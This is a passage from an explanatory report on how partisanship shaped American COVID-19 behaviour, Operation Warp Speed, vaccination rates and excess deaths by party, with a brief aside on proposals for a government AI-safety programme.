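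The finding also complicates Macedo and Lee's case against closures, because much of the economic damage to shops and restaurants would have happened without any orders. Syverson told Chicago Booth that the main cause of the recession was the virus, or people's fear of it. Officials did close the schools, however, so most of the argument about lost education is unaffected.

### Whether masks and closures worked

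The partisan gap in following the disputed measures mattered less if those measures did little. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest trial of masks, which ran in rural Bangladesh from November 2020 to April 2021 and included about 342,000 adults. Researchers randomly chose some of 600 villages to receive free masks, information, reminders and encouragement from local leaders. Proper mask-wearing was 42% in those villages, compared with 13% in the others, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests were about 9% lower.

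The benefit was clearer for surgical masks than for cloth ones. In villages that received surgical masks, confirmed infections among people aged 60 or over fell by about 35%. But people in the mask villages also kept their distance slightly more, which may explain some of the difference. Chikina, Pegden and Recht pointed out that field staff knew which villages had received masks and had enrolled more people there. They said this imbalance could have biased a result based on a small difference in cases.

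In January 2023 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. Jefferson and colleagues pooled trials, most from before COVID-19, that compared wearing masks with not wearing them. They concluded that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference to flu-like or COVID-like illness. The best estimate was a 5% reduction, but the data were consistent with anything from a 16% reduction to a 9% increase.

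Tom Jefferson, the review's lead author, told an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference, and commentators presented the review as proof that masks do not work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, replied in March that this was a misreading. She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. Many people in the trials did not wear the masks they were given, so the trials provide little evidence about the effect of wearing a good mask consistently.

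Soares-Weiser's reading fits the numbers better. The review included the Bangladesh trial, whose result lies within the review's range. Both are compatible with a modest benefit from promoting masks, and neither supports a claim that mandates alone could have stopped the epidemic. If the Bangladesh result carried over to the United States, an 11-point partisan gap in mask use would change infections by only about 3%. Differences in contacts probably mattered more, as they did in a simulated epidemic that Soria and colleagues based on their survey. When people in the simulation mixed at random, Republicans' behaviour led to 15% more infections among them over a year than among Democrats. If everyone in the simulation had behaved as cautiously as the most careful group, the peak would have been 47% lower, and there would have been about 18% fewer deaths.

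No comparable trial exists for closures, and Goolsbee and Syverson's result shows why comparing states cannot settle the matter. If people in states with loose rules stayed at home almost as much as people in states with strict ones, death rates would differ little even if staying at home saved many lives. Lee's finding that stricter states did no better before vaccines is therefore some evidence that orders added little, but very weak evidence against distancing. Phone records are also an imperfect guide. Parker and colleagues found that cases generally grew faster two weeks after people moved around more, but in about a third of counties they grew more slowly.

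Britain's official Covid-19 Inquiry reached a firmer view in its November 2025 report on political decision-making, which found that the government had done too little, too late. It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The inquiry also thought that milder measures taken sooner might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary, and it acknowledged lasting harm to children, the economy and the treatment of other diseases. The estimate of deaths depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved without an order, and the American evidence suggests that many would have stayed at home anyway.

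### How much of the gap party explains

Most of the measured gap between Republicans and Democrats in contacts and mask-wearing remains after researchers adjust for where people live, what they do and how badly the virus has hit their area. Party may not explain all of the remainder, because Republicans and Democrats also differ in their attitudes to risk, government and science, and few studies can separate these attitudes from loyalty to a leader. However, adjusting for mask mandates understates party's influence if governors issued or refused the mandates for partisan reasons.

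Smaller studies also link distancing to factors other than party. *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior* (Nikolov, Pape and colleagues, 2020) surveyed about 900 people, who were richer and more often female than the general population. Republicans distanced less, but so did white people, people with higher incomes and people who underestimated how fast an epidemic grows.

Researchers disagree about whether party influenced mask use more than local norms did. *The health costs of losing political representation* cites a study in which party predicted mask use better than anything else, and local rules did not offset it. *Local Norms, Political Partisanship, and Pandemic Response* found that what neighbours did mattered at least as much. In its experiment, in March and April 2021, some people were told how common masks had become in their state. This strengthened Republicans'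 stated intention to wear one, and independents' even more, especially in places where few people did. Intentions are easier to change than habits, but the result counts against the idea that Republicans were rejecting masks simply because Democrats wore them.

On this evidence, party probably explains most of the difference in behaviour between Republicans and Democrats in the first year, but only a small part of how much Americans changed their behaviour overall. To estimate its effect more firmly, researchers would need records that follow the same people from before the pandemic and link their movements and contacts to their own party, job, health and news sources, rather than their county's. They would also need to give randomly chosen groups the same advice from different political leaders and measure what people did afterwards.

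## How Operation Warp Speed produced vaccines in a divided country

Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, depended mainly on two government departments and six drug companies or partnerships, whereas distancing and masks depended on the habits of hundreds of millions of people. The programme began in May 2020, while Americans were arguing about when to reopen, and by December the FDA had authorised two vaccines. No earlier vaccine had gone from a virus's genetic sequence to public use in under a year.

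### From launch to authorisation

Trump announced the programme on 15 May 2020 as a joint effort of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense. Moncef Slaoui, a vaccine scientist from the drug industry, led the scientific work, and Gustave Perna, an army general, ran operations. Vanity Fair (2023) reported that Slaoui left Moderna's board and sold his shares in the company to take the job. In an interview carried by 1619 Education, Slaoui recalled that the first thing he asked the officials recruiting him was whether anyone would interfere.

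The programme's stated goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. Developing a vaccine generally takes ten years or more, partly because companies finish one stage before paying for the next. They test safety in a few dozen volunteers (phase 1), then dosage and side effects in up to a few hundred (phase 2), then effectiveness in a much larger group (phase 3). Most large-scale manufacturing comes last, because a company that starts early may have to throw the doses away if the vaccine fails.

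Warp Speed changed the order of these stages and moved much of the financial risk to the government:

1. Officials looked for vaccines that could enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020 and that companies could produce in quantities above 100 million doses by mid-2021.
2. They backed six candidates of three different types. Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein from the virus's surface, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Janssen and AstraZeneca delivered similar instructions inside a harmless virus, while Novavax and Sanofi-GSK injected the protein itself.
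3. The government ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and most companies began large-scale manufacturing during their trials.
4. Companies overlapped trial phases and ran some animal studies at the same time as human trials. They still collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials.
5. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines for emergency use in December, instead of waiting until it could grant full licences.

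Using several types of vaccine made it more likely that at least one would work. Suppose each of the six candidates had a 30% chance of success. If their outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If the two vaccines of each type always succeeded or failed together, there would be only three independent chances, and the probability would fall to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Under the same assumption, the probability with six vaccines of a single type would be 30%.

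The departments also dealt with practical obstacles. Managers at one vaccine factory told the GAO they had waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that were normally ready to ship within a week. Officials used the Defense Production Act to move vaccine companies' orders ahead of other customers', and the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions. The State Department helped foreign technicians get visas so they could install equipment.

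### The contracts and the missed target

By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion. The total had reached at least $20 billion by 14 March 2021, according to a second GAO audit, published that April. The table shows the terms of each company's first order for 100 million doses, as the GAO recorded them.

| Company | First order | When the government paid | Authorised by 27 March 2021 |
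|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation | Yes |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | As the company met milestones | Yes |
| Janssen | $1 billion | As the company met milestones | Yes |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | As the company met milestones | No |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | As the company met milestones | No |
| Sanofi-GSK | $1.8 billion | As the company met milestones | No |

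Moderna's contract paid an extra $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021. Several contracts let the government cancel if a vaccine failed, though it would still owe some companies for work already done. Half the candidates had no authorisation by late March 2021, which is unsurprising for a plan that paid for more vaccines than the country needed.

The size of the programme's shortfall depends on which version of its target is used. At the launch, Slaoui said it would deliver "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, a forecast that BioCentury judged roughly ten times too high. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, which was 21% of the 300 million goal and about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to deliver by the end of March.

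Slaoui and a colleague had set a later date in a 2020 journal article, quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, aiming for 300 million doses in the first half of 2021. Companies had released 226 million by 29 March, so on that schedule the programme was doing well. The early promises still did damage, because states had planned clinics around doses that did not arrive.

### What earlier research and Pfizer contributed

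Officials told the GAO that the vaccine companies, in some cases with government help, had developed the underlying technology before Warp Speed paid them. The officials knew of no new invention that had come from the programme's money.

Scientists had worked on mRNA for decades. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who later won a Nobel Prize, showed in 2005 how to alter it so that it did not set off a harmful immune reaction. The Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology, and government scientists helped design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. The company gave its first volunteer a dose in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began. Perna credited this earlier research. KTLA quoted him as telling a podcast that the scientists "didn't just wake up one day and start working on it".

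Pfizer paid for its own trial, although its German partner, BioNTech, had a grant of up to €375 million from the German government. Because Pfizer took no American development money, it refused to let federal officials observe production in its factories. The GAO lists Pfizer as the only one of the six companies without such money. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists AstraZeneca and Novavax as having none either, so official accounts differ about how much the government paid for development and how much for doses.

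The first vaccine might therefore have reached the FDA at about the same time without Warp Speed. Pfizer still benefited from a guaranteed customer and priority access to supplies. The programme probably made more difference to Moderna, which was much smaller and had never sold a vaccine. It also let the United States place large orders early with several possible suppliers. No one can say exactly how many months the programme saved, because no comparable country went without vaccines from these companies.

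### Why party conflict did not stop it

Developing a vaccine is a best-effort task, in which one success can make up for several failures, so the programme did not need everyone's cooperation. About 44,000 people volunteered for Pfizer's main trial and 30,000 for Moderna's. Millions of others could distrust the government, or refuse to wear masks, without slowing either trial.

The government could also pay for what it needed, and drug companies could accept billion-dollar orders whether or not they shared the president's views. Much of the money came from relief laws that Congress passed before the parties had fully divided, including the CARES Act of March 2020, which the Senate approved 96 to 0. Officials could then sign contracts without a vote in Congress on each one.

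Both parties wanted a vaccine, though for partly different reasons. Trump disliked closures and was running for re-election, and a vaccine could end the crisis without more closures. Democrats who supported closures saw them as a way to protect people until a vaccine arrived. When Biden took office, he dropped the name Operation Warp Speed but kept the partnership and most of its leadership structure. In February 2021, his administration ordered another 100 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna.

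This agreement was easier to reach because a vaccine threatened few people's livelihoods. Its makers stood to profit, and the cost to taxpayers was small compared with the trillions the government spent on relief. A programme that required companies to give up a profitable product would have had determined opponents from the start.

### The fear of a rushed vaccine

Division arose over whether the FDA would approve a vaccine too early. In August 2020 Trump suggested that one could be ready around the time of the 3 November election. The CDC then asked states to prepare to distribute vaccines by 1 November. Nine drug companies publicly promised to meet rigorous standards.

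Many people in both parties worried that vaccine approval would be rushed or political, but the size of the partisan gap depended on the question. The Pew Research Center found in September that 86% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans worried more about approval coming too fast than too slowly. In late August, 82% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans were concerned that politics was influencing approval more than science, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *78% of Americans think vaccine approval process is too politics-driven*. The gap was far wider in KFF's *Most Americans Worry Political Pressure Will Lead to Premature Approval* (2020), which asked about pressure from the Trump administration, with 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans fearing that the FDA would rush.

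Democratic politicians encouraged these doubts. Kamala Harris, the party's candidate for vice president, said that she would take a vaccine if doctors recommended it but not on Trump's word alone. This was also a party cue, though a conditional one. In Gallup polls, the share of Democrats willing to be vaccinated fell from 83% in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hesitancy a growing obstacle to coronavirus vaccine*, to 53% in September, only four points above the figure for Republicans. Pew found a wider gap between the parties that month but also recorded a sharp fall among Democrats.

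Officials at the FDA wanted companies to follow trial participants for two months after their last dose before applying for authorisation, which would almost certainly rule out a vaccine before the election. According to a press account in a U.S. House of Representatives (2024) hearing record, the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, angrily told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to drop the rule. The account relied on two unnamed officials. But an administration official defended blocking the rule, saying there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the extra requirement, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *White House nixes tougher FDA guidelines on vaccine approval* (2020).

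On 6 October the FDA published the two-month standard anyway, in documents on its website, according to WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*. The White House then unexpectedly approved the standard. Moderna had already agreed to wait until late November, and Pfizer's chief executive said his company would never discuss the FDA's standards with the White House, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines*.

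Pfizer announced its results on 9 November, six days after the election, and Trump accused the FDA and Democrats of denying him a victory. The company applied for authorisation on 20 November, so the rule may have delayed the application by a week or two. But it also let the FDA show that it had resisted the White House. Gallup found that Democrats' willingness to be vaccinated had recovered to 69% in a survey that ended on 1 November, before anyone knew how well the vaccines worked. The FDA's stand may have reassured them. It may also have helped that the election was days away and there was still no vaccine, which removed the reason to suspect a political approval. Republicans' willingness stayed at 49%.

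This dispute is also evidence against the idea that distrust of vaccines is a fixed trait of one party. In the summer and autumn of 2020, Democrats' opinions changed most, in response to who was in charge.

### How many lives the vaccines saved

The best-known estimate, from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson and colleagues, 2022), is that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. The researchers fitted a model of the virus's spread to excess deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. When they used officially reported COVID-19 deaths instead, the estimate was 14.4 million.

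In *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020–2024*, Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) reached a much lower estimate of about 2.5 million lives saved over nearly four years, with a plausible range of 1.4 million to 4 million. They estimated how many vaccinated people in each age group became infected, how many of them would have died without the vaccine, and what share of those people it protected. About 90% of those saved were 60 or older.

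The first method's estimate is probably too high because it assumes people would have mixed just as much if no vaccine had arrived. Americans had repeatedly become more careful when deaths rose, and many would have done so again. The second method leaves out most of the people vaccines protected indirectly by slowing the virus's spread in 2021, and it makes more cautious assumptions about how deadly infection was. The true figure may well lie between the two estimates, but they are too far apart for an average to mean much.

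Neither figure measures Warp Speed's effect, because both include vaccines made in China and elsewhere with no American help, and people would have received some of the others without the programme. Trump's claim that the programme saved tens of millions of lives therefore goes beyond even the higher estimate.

The programme was still very good value. Steele and colleagues (2022) at the CDC estimated that vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths among vaccinated American adults by the end of September 2021. The $20 billion committed by March comes to about $85,000 for each death prevented. If Warp Speed deserved credit for only a tenth of those, the figure would be about $850,000. Federal agencies commonly value a rule that prevents one death at more than $10 million. Later purchases and the cost of giving the shots would raise the cost per death prevented, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

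### Cancelled projects and changing loyalties

Trump was eager to claim credit for the vaccines at first. In November 2020 he told reporters not to let Biden take credit "because the vaccines were me", Newsday recalled. But some of his supporters had turned against the vaccines by the end of 2021, when a crowd booed him for saying he had taken a booster dose. The partisan gap in vaccination grew over the same period.

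In his second term Trump appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, to lead the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In May 2025 HHS revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August HHS announced that it was ending 22 more mRNA projects, worth nearly $500 million, at the federal agency that prepares for biological threats. The cancelled work included research at Emory University, and HHS also rejected proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). Some final-stage contracts could continue, and mRNA projects elsewhere in HHS were unaffected.

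Kennedy's department said that mRNA vaccines were ineffective against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. Protection against catching COVID-19 did fade as new variants appeared, but protection against severe illness and death lasted better and accounts for most of the vaccines' estimated benefit. The technology is also worth keeping for its speed, because developers can begin work on an mRNA vaccine as soon as they have a virus's genetic sequence.

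Trump's position wavered. In late August 2025 he compared Warp Speed to "one of the greatest achievements ever", according to the Associated Press's *Operation Warp Speed was one of Trump's biggest achievements*. Days later he asked drug companies for proof and wrote that he hoped the programme was as "BRILLIANT" as many believed (The Washington Times, 2025). Pfizer and Moderna answered by pointing to hundreds of published studies.

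When Kennedy appeared before a Senate committee on 4 September, much of the praise for Trump's programme came from Democrats, the Associated Press noted. Senator Maggie Hassan called it "a monumental achievement", and Senator Raphael Warnock said that Trump should fire Kennedy. The Republican Bill Cassidy, a doctor, said that Trump deserved a Nobel Prize for the programme. Kennedy agreed that Trump deserved credit, although he had once called the COVID-19 shots the "deadliest vaccine ever made", according to Word & Brown's *Trump Is Back To Touting His COVID Shot* (2025). Democrats had an obvious reason to praise the programme, since this embarrassed the health secretary. Republicans were divided.

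Federal vaccine policy has moved in conflicting directions in 2026. Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *CDC Awards Pfizer $1.24 Billion for Updated Covid Vaccines* that the CDC had agreed to buy about $1.24 billion of updated COVID-19 vaccines from Pfizer. The article, published in a right-wing magazine, called the purchase a blow to Kennedy's movement. An FDA panel unanimously supported a flu vaccine from Moderna, and a federal court blocked Kennedy's attempts to change vaccine policy, according to headlines in BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. But in August Trump signed an order that aims to reduce the number of recommended childhood vaccines and split the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three. Alvarado (2026) noted in *Trump signs order seeking to upend childhood vaccine schedule* that the order came with no new scientific evidence.

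Warp Speed started quickly because a few officials had the authority to sign contracts in 2020 without waiting for the public to agree. The same concentration of authority made it easy for a few officials to cancel later mRNA projects in 2025.

### Proposals to do the same for AI safety

Some writers have called for a government programme on this scale to make AI safe. In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" in Politico, named after the American atomic bomb programme. He wanted the government to bring the leading AI companies together to share their plans in confidence, and to have the most powerful models trained in secure, government-owned data centres. In 2024 a congressional commission on China also called for a Manhattan Project, but its aim was to build general AI before China did. A safety programme could drift towards that aim, especially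 if its researchers needed to build more capable systems to study them.

Warp Speed's contracts would also be hard to copy. The government could promise to buy vaccines before they existed because there was an agreed way to test whether they worked. The FDA had said in advance that a vaccine must be at least 50% effective, and trials could measure that within months. No accepted test can show that an AI system much more capable than people is safe, so officials would not know when to pay. They could start with narrower products that outsiders can check, such as tools that detect deception in existing models, and fund several competing approaches at once. They would also need a way to make companies use the tools that worked. Warp Speed offers no model for this, because it did not require anyone to be vaccinated.

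## Vaccination and deaths by party

In 2020 Republicans had more contacts than Democrats and wore masks less, but those differences were modest, and people who took few precautions could infect those who took more. Vaccination is a better test of whether partisanship caused deaths. By the spring of 2021 every American adult could get a free vaccine, which protected mainly the person who took it from severe illness. If Republicans died at higher rates because of their own choices, the difference should have appeared after that.

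### Who took the vaccines

People remember whether they have been vaccinated better than how often they wore a mask, so polls measure the partisan gap in vaccination fairly well. In an August 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 73% of adults said they had received at least one dose, close to the share of about three-quarters in CDC records.

The partisan gap in vaccination widened once supply no longer limited who could get a dose. KFF (2021), a health-policy organisation, found that 43% of adults had not had a dose in April 2021 and 27% had not in October. Over those months, Republicans rose from 42% of the unvaccinated to 60%, and Democrats fell from 36% to 17%. Multiplied together, these shares imply that unvaccinated Democrats fell from about 15% of all adults to 5%, while unvaccinated Republicans fell only from 18% to 16%. Sampling error could move each figure by a few points, but most of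 the people who got their first dose in that period were clearly not Republicans.

In KFF's analysis, party predicted vaccination better than race, education or insurance. Even so, 59% of Republicans had received a dose by October. Among vaccinated Republicans, 73% called vaccination a personal choice, while 81% of vaccinated Democrats called it everyone's responsibility. Among fully vaccinated Republicans, 38% did not plan to get a booster.

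*Behind political affiliation* found the same pattern in county records. Counties that reliably voted Democratic in the last four presidential elections always had higher vaccination rates than reliably Republican ones. The gap widened after the spring of 2021, and Biden's mandates that autumn did not close it.

The table continues the series. The New York Times compiled the December 2021 figures, which appear in Science Feedback's *Evidence suggests political partisanship associated with higher COVID-19 mortality rates*. The later rows come from Pew surveys, reported in NKyTribune's *More Americans opt out of COVID-19 vaccinations*, Pew Research Center's *More Americans report getting a flu shot than the updated COVID-19 vaccine* and Pew Research Center's *Have changes to CDC guidelines influenced Americans’ COVID-19 vaccine decisions?*

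| Period | Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | At least one dose | 91% | 60% | 31 |
| January 2022 | At least one dose | 90% | 64% | 26 |
| 2023–24 season | Updated vaccine | 42% | 15% | 27 |
| 2024–25 season | Updated vaccine | 42% | 12% | 30 |
| October 2025 | Had or wanted the updated vaccine | 64% | 17% at most | At least 47 |

The first two rows come from different sources, so the apparent narrowing of the gap between them may not be real. The last row includes people's intentions as well as doses received, because the 2025–26 season had only just begun. By late October, 20% of Democrats had received that season's vaccine and 83% of Republicans did not want it. The CDC had stopped recommending it for nearly everyone earlier that month, but many people had made up their minds before then. In a poll that KFF (2025) published in August,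 70% of Democrats expected to get the shot and 59% of Republicans said they definitely would not.

A gap of about 30 points is a larger relative difference when few people in either party take the vaccine. In January 2022 Democrats were 1.4 times as likely as Republicans to have had a dose. In the 2024–25 season they were 3.5 times as likely to have had the updated vaccine.

The change in the partisan gap among older people matters most, because they are far more likely to die of COVID-19. In 2021, when the virus was killing the most people, the gap between older Democrats and older Republicans in taking the first vaccines was only 15 points, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't plan to get another COVID shot* (2024). By early 2025 the gap among people aged 65 or over had reached 46 points, with 69% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans vaccinated that season. Many older Republicans do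 accept other vaccines, and in the same survey 56% of them had had a flu shot, compared with 78% of older Democrats.

### Matching deaths to voter files

Death records do not include party, so researchers can rarely tell how a dead person voted. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, linked individual death records to 2017 voter files from Florida and Ohio, the only states whose older files they could readily obtain. The files predate the pandemic, so nobody had chosen a party in response to it. The study left out independents, supporters of smaller parties and anyone who died before the age of 25.

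The linked records cover 538,159 deaths between January 2018 and December 2021, including 258,470 during the pandemic. Wallace and colleagues used the deaths from 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people would have died without the pandemic. They grouped voters by county, party and age, and fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of events, to each group's weekly deaths in those two years. They then used the model to predict weekly deaths for 2020 and 2021. The excess death rate is (O − E) / E, where O is the number of people who died and E is the number the model predicted.

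This method compares each party with its own past. If Republicans had always died at a higher rate than Democrats of the same age, that would raise both E and O, so it would not count as excess. The excess for both parties stayed close to zero before the pandemic, as it should if the method works.

| Period | Republican excess | Democratic excess | Adjusted gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
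| 13 March 2020 to 31 March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 | −2.5 to 0.3 |
| 1 April to 31 December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 | 6.0 to 9.3 |
| Whole period | 22.1% | 18.5% | 2.8 | 1.6 to 3.7 |

Wallace and colleagues calculated the adjusted gap by comparing Republicans and Democrats of similar age in the same state and week. This adjustment changed the first-year gap from slightly worse for Republicans to slightly better for them, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Deaths surged similarly in both parties in the winter of 2020–21. A gap opened in the summer of 2021, after every adult in the two states had become eligible for a vaccine, and widened that autumn.

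Suppose the model had predicted 1,000 deaths in each party from April to December 2021. At the observed rates, 1,258 Republicans and 1,181 Democrats would have died. The Republican excess of 258 is 43% larger than the Democratic excess of 181. This 43% is the study's best-known figure, and it is easy to misread because it compares only deaths above the model's prediction. Relative to that prediction, total deaths were about 6.5% higher among Republicans than among Democrats (1,258 / 1,181 = 1.065).

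In the first year of the pandemic, Republicans across the country distanced less and wore masks less often than Democrats, yet in these two states their excess death rate was no higher. One likely reason is that distancing protects neighbours as well as the person who does it, so the harm from not distancing fell on people in both parties.

### Why the first version gave larger numbers

Much of the press coverage drew on a working paper that the same team had released a year earlier. *Excess death rates for Republicans and Democrats during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2022) estimated that the excess death rate was 76% higher for Republicans than for Democrats overall, and 153% higher once vaccines were widely available. The figures in the published paper are 15% and 43%.

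Most of the drop comes from a larger denominator. In the working paper, the team compared deaths with 2019 alone and found them 10.3% above normal in the two states. When the team used the Poisson model, fitted to both 2018 and 2019, the figure was 20.5%. The team also relinked the data to the death records in the meantime, so the new baseline may not account for the whole change.

The same gap in percentage points is a larger percentage of a low excess death rate than of a high one. In the working paper, the gap after vaccines was 10.4 points, or 153% of a Democratic excess death rate of about 6.8%. If the Democratic rate had been 18.1%, as in the published version, 10.4 points would have been 57% of it. The published gap was also smaller, at 7.7 points, which brought the figure down to 43%.

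The gap in points is therefore the better figure to quote. The overall gap also changed between versions, from 5.4 points to 2.8, but in both it was small or absent in the first year and clear after vaccines arrived.

### Florida, Ohio and the missing vaccination records

Almost all of the gap came from Ohio. Over the whole pandemic period, Florida's Republicans did not have a significantly higher excess death rate than its Democrats. The states may differ because they record party differently. Floridians register with a party, while Ohio counts people as Republicans or Democrats if they recently voted in that party's primary. Primary voters tend to be more committed, so the Ohio comparison may be between stronger partisans. Because the result differs so much between the two states, it is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

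The gap in excess death rates also varied by age. Republicans had clearly higher rates at ages 75 to 84 and 85 or over. Among people aged 25 to 64, the difference could have been due to chance, and among those aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher rate. Vaccination alone would not explain that reversal, because Republicans over 65 were also less likely than Democrats to have had the first vaccines.

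The most serious limitation is that Wallace and colleagues knew each county's vaccination rate but not who had been vaccinated. After April 2021, Republicans had much higher excess deaths than Democrats in counties with low vaccination rates, while the two parties hardly differed in the most vaccinated counties. We would expect this pattern if the gap came from deaths among unvaccinated Republicans. But counties with low vaccination rates may also have had fewer doctors or more chronic illness, which could have harmed Republicans more than Democrats once the Delta variant arrived. The death records also lacked causes of death and included only about 83.5% of the deaths the CDC counted nationally.

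Wallace and colleagues say that party affiliation may be a proxy for other risks, such as medical conditions or lack of health insurance. The timing makes some of these explanations harder to believe. Most Republicans with diabetes in 2021 already had it in 2020, when Republicans' excess deaths were no higher than Democrats'. Any explanation has to involve something that began to matter more in summer 2021. Vaccination is the obvious candidate, though a new variant could also have changed which conditions were most dangerous.

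### What county death rates can and cannot show

Most other research on the subject compares places. Neil Jay Sehgal of the University of Maryland and his colleagues studied 3,109 counties from January 2020 to October 2021, according to CIDRAP's *Republican US counties saw more COVID-19 deaths*. Their main finding was that counties that voted heavily for Trump had about 73 more COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents than counties that voted heavily for Biden (Blake, 2022, *The Deadly Price of Pandemic Politics*). The team adjusted for race, ethnicity and other factors that might affect the risk of infection.

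Vaccination explained only about a tenth of that difference, or roughly 7 of the 73 deaths. Fierce Healthcare reported that the gap was apparent before vaccines became available and grew afterwards. This seems to contradict Wallace and colleagues, who found no gap in the first year and a large one later.

The findings conflict partly because the studies cover different periods. Sehgal's team counted deaths over 22 months, and for the first 15, most adults could not yet have been fully vaccinated. Vaccination cannot explain deaths that happened before people could get the vaccine, so it was bound to account for a smaller share of the total than of the deaths after April 2021.

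The other part is the ecological fallacy, since a county's death rate does not show which of its residents died. For example, one county could be 70% Republican and another 30% Republican, with everyone else a Democrat. Regardless of party, 300 of every 100,000 residents might die in the first county, because hospitals are far away, and 230 in the second. The more Republican county has 70 more deaths per 100,000, yet within each county Republicans and Democrats are equally likely to die.

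Comparing counties can also understate a real difference between Republicans and Democrats. Suppose instead that Republicans die at a rate of 300 per 100,000 everywhere, and Democrats at 230. The mostly Republican county then has 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 230 = 279 deaths per 100,000, and the mostly Democratic county has 251. The counties differ by only 28, although the parties differ by 70. A researcher cannot distinguish these two cases from county totals alone, and adjusting for hospitals or income helps only if she has measured the factor that matters.

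The county pattern also changed as the virus spread. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* divides the pandemic's first year into three periods. Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections were hit first. From May to September 2020, the worst-hit places were Republican counties with large Black and Hispanic populations, so a county's death rate can't be taken as the death rate of its Republicans. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties, even after adjustment for social disadvantage.

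That last county result is evidence that partisan division did harm before vaccines, and Wallace and colleagues' finding for the same winter does not refute it. If a county's residents and officials let the virus spread, Democrats there die too, so the national county data would show a gap that a comparison of individuals in two states might miss. The county result does not establish that Republicans were at greater risk than Democrats in the same county.

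Comparisons of whole states suggest that the governor's party mattered less than the voters'. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* covers the period up to July 2022 and reports no significant link between a state's death rate and its governor's party. Republicans governed five of the ten states with the lowest standardised death rates, including Ohio. But states where a larger share of people voted for Trump in 2020 had more infections and deaths. Stronger health systems were associated with more vaccination in states that voted for Biden, but not in states that voted for Trump. One interpretation is that extra doctors and clinics help only where people want their services, though this evidence again compares places rather than individuals. A low state death rate can also hide a partisan difference, since Wallace and colleagues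 found nearly all of the difference between Republicans and Democrats in Ohio.

### Deaths from causes other than COVID-19

Elder and O'Brian (2026), in *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, found that conservatives and liberals also died at different rates from diseases other than COVID-19, so vaccines don't explain the whole difference in deaths. They used Add Health, a survey that has followed a national sample of Americans since they were at school in 1994. Interviewers measured weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and inflammation, and the survey's managers later checked who had died and of what. The survey asked about ideology, from very liberal to very conservative, but had no usable question about party.

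In 2008–09, health on these five measures did not differ discernibly by ideology. By 2016–18, the most conservative respondents were the least healthy. About half of the growth in the gap between liberals and conservatives came from people who had switched sides, because those who became conservative were less healthy than those who became liberal. Another third came from people who had not switched. So some of the gap reflects who joins each side rather than an effect of conservatism on health.

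Deaths followed. Between 2020 and 2022 about 0.2% of very liberal respondents died of internal causes, meaning diseases rather than accidents, violence or overdoses. The figure for very conservative respondents was 1.14 percentage points higher. Elder and O'Brian then separated COVID-19 from everything else:

| Compared with very liberal respondents | Other internal causes (points) | COVID-19 (points) |
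|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.38 | +0.03 |
| Moderate | +0.68 | +0.07 |
| Conservative | +0.47 | +0.28 |
| Very conservative | +0.81 | +0.34 |

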